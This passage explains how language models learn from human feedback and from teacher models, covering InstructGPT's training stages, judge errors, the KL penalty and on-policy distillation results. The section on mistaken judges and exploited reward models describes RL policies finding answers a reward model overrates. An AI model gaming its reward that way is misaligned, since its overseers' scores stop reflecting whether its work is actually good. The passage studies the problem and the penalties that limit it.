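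3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote answers to new prompts and learned to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The first stage is BC, where each token a contractor wrote is an action label. The training data had 12,725 prompts with answers, some of which the researchers made by recombining a contractor's examples. Answers averaged 38 tokens for prompts that contractors wrote and 88 for those from customers. The training data and a small validation set together contain about 620,000 action labels.

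The second stage is related to IRL because it infers a reward from human behaviour, but here the behaviour is choosing between answers. It used 33,207 prompts, each with four to nine answers to rank. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The third stage used 31,144 prompts and no human labels.

In the RL stage, the environment presents a prompt, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it and the run ends. These environment steps require only computation, but more than BC does. For the largest model, the RL stage took 60 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total computation) and supervised fine-tuning took 4.9. Both are small compared with the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training.

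About 73% of the time, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. InstructGPT had also learned from far more human data, so we cannot infer from this whether an hour spent ranking answers improves a model more than an hour spent writing them.

### Mistaken judges and exploited reward models

A reward model learns its judges' mistakes along with their preferences. For InstructGPT, pairs of contractors agreed only 73% of the time, and usually only one contractor ranked each set of answers, to save money. InstructGPT also tended to hedge. When somebody asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts.

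Judges also miss problems that don't show up in a clip. The standard robot tasks penalise large motor forces, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because force isn't directly visible in a video. A person watching a real robot could therefore prefer a movement that was wearing out its motors. In Qbert, the learner never got past the first level with human judgements, possibly because clips of a second or two of that game are confusing to watch. To measure the effect of such errors, the researchers also used a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, a human comparison was 50–100% as useful as one from the program.

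Even with careful judges, the reward model is reliable only for behaviour like the examples they saw. RL searches for whatever scores highest, which includes answers that the model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for every token:

β × log(π(token) / π_SFT(token))

Here π is the policy in training, π_SFT is the fine-tuned model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π gives a token a probability of 80% and π_SFT gave it 8%, the penalty for writing that token is 2.3β. The penalty keeps the policy's text similar to what the contractors judged, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

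### A larger model as the expert

A second language model can replace the human. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a teacher model, which is usually larger. The simplest method is BC on text generated by the teacher, but this makes the student prone to compounding error.

*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) drew on DAgger to avoid this. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher calculates the probability it would have assigned to each token at that point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Interaction can help here because the student is often too small to represent the teacher's policy, a mismatch that Viano and colleagues call typical of distillation.

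One common penalty for a token is

log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token)

If the student gave a token it wrote a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the penalty is 2.3. The average of this penalty over the tokens the student might write is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two models have identical probabilities. The forward version averages over the teacher's tokens instead. Minimising the forward version pushes a small student to spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, so it can end up giving weight to poor text that falls between the teacher's likely answers. The reverse version favours concentrating on some of those likely answers, which makes the student's output less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the task.

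DAgger's expert names one action per state, while a teacher model can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Handling all of these probabilities takes a lot of memory. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier work uses only the probability of the token the student wrote.

These interactive labels take little compute, because the smaller model does the slow work of writing and the teacher can score a finished answer in a single pass. *Flash-OPD* (2026) proves that the score at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so training can also use an answer that stops halfway, whereas RL that rewards correct answers normally has to wait for the end.

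### What distillation saves

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, the teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students between 77 million and 800 million. Training the students on text they generated took roughly twice as much computation as training them on a fixed dataset, but it needed far less data. On a news summarisation task, a student trained on its own summaries of 5% of the articles, without reference summaries, did better than one trained by ordinary distillation on all the articles and their reference summaries.

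Later studies compare the method with longer BC and with RL. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, starts with an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. The company estimated that reaching 70% through BC would have taken about two million prompts in total and nine times as much additional computation as distillation, or 30 times as much if the teacher's answers had to be written first. The BC estimate is extrapolated from a trend line because nobody ran that training.

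Thinking Machines also cites results from Qwen3's developers. A student model that started at 55.0% on the same test reached 67.6% with RL, which took 17,920 GPU hours, and 74.4% with on-policy distillation, which took 1,800.

A student learns more from each attempt with a teacher model because the teacher grades every token. RL on correct answers gives one number for a whole attempt, however long, so the learner must work out which steps mattered. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases where the reasoning went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from those phrases.

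These savings leave out the computation used to train the teacher. In a more direct test, Thinking Machines trained a model by RL, then used it to teach a copy of the model it had started from. The copy matched its teacher using 50 to 100 times less computation than RL had, but only because RL had already found a good policy. Training a teacher is worthwhile if it can serve many students, or if somebody else has already trained it.

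By 2026 several large developers were using the method. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers, which graded text it had written. The method can also work on a small scale. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student trained on a single machine with eight processors learned its teacher's shorter style of reasoning without losing performance and without any reward for the task.

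### What the student takes over from its teacher

Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL penalty "unhackable" because a student can only reduce it by writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability. This prevents the student from scoring well by exploiting flaws in a reward model, but the teacher can still be wrong.

Li and colleagues found that learning from a teacher can erase almost all of a student's gains from RL. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that RL had improved at mathematics, and the teacher was the same model before RL. The student's performance fell almost exactly to its earlier level. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family lowered the student's performance to about the same level, even though that teacher had scored slightly higher than the student. The two teachers evidently gave nearly the same guidance on the text that the student wrote,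 so the student did not benefit from the larger teacher's better test scores.

The same effect can be useful. Thinking Machines trained a model on internal company documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation on general chat prompts, with the original model as the teacher, then brought instruction-following back up to 83%. The document score rose to 41% rather than falling, perhaps because the chat prompts were unrelated to the documents.

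Li and colleagues conclude that a good teacher needs abilities that the student's training has not already covered, and must reason similarly enough to the student. If their reasoning differs too much, they recommend first training the student with some BC on the teacher's answers. They also found that the teacher's scores become less reliable further into a long answer, where the text is more likely to have drifted from what the teacher would write.

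A separate reward can correct some of the faults a student model inherits from its teacher. Large models make up facts when they summarise, and a student that copies one will probably do the same. Agarwal and colleagues combined distillation with RL, using a reward from another model that checked whether the article supported the summary. The student's summaries became more faithful to the articles than the teacher's, although the student was 12 times smaller.
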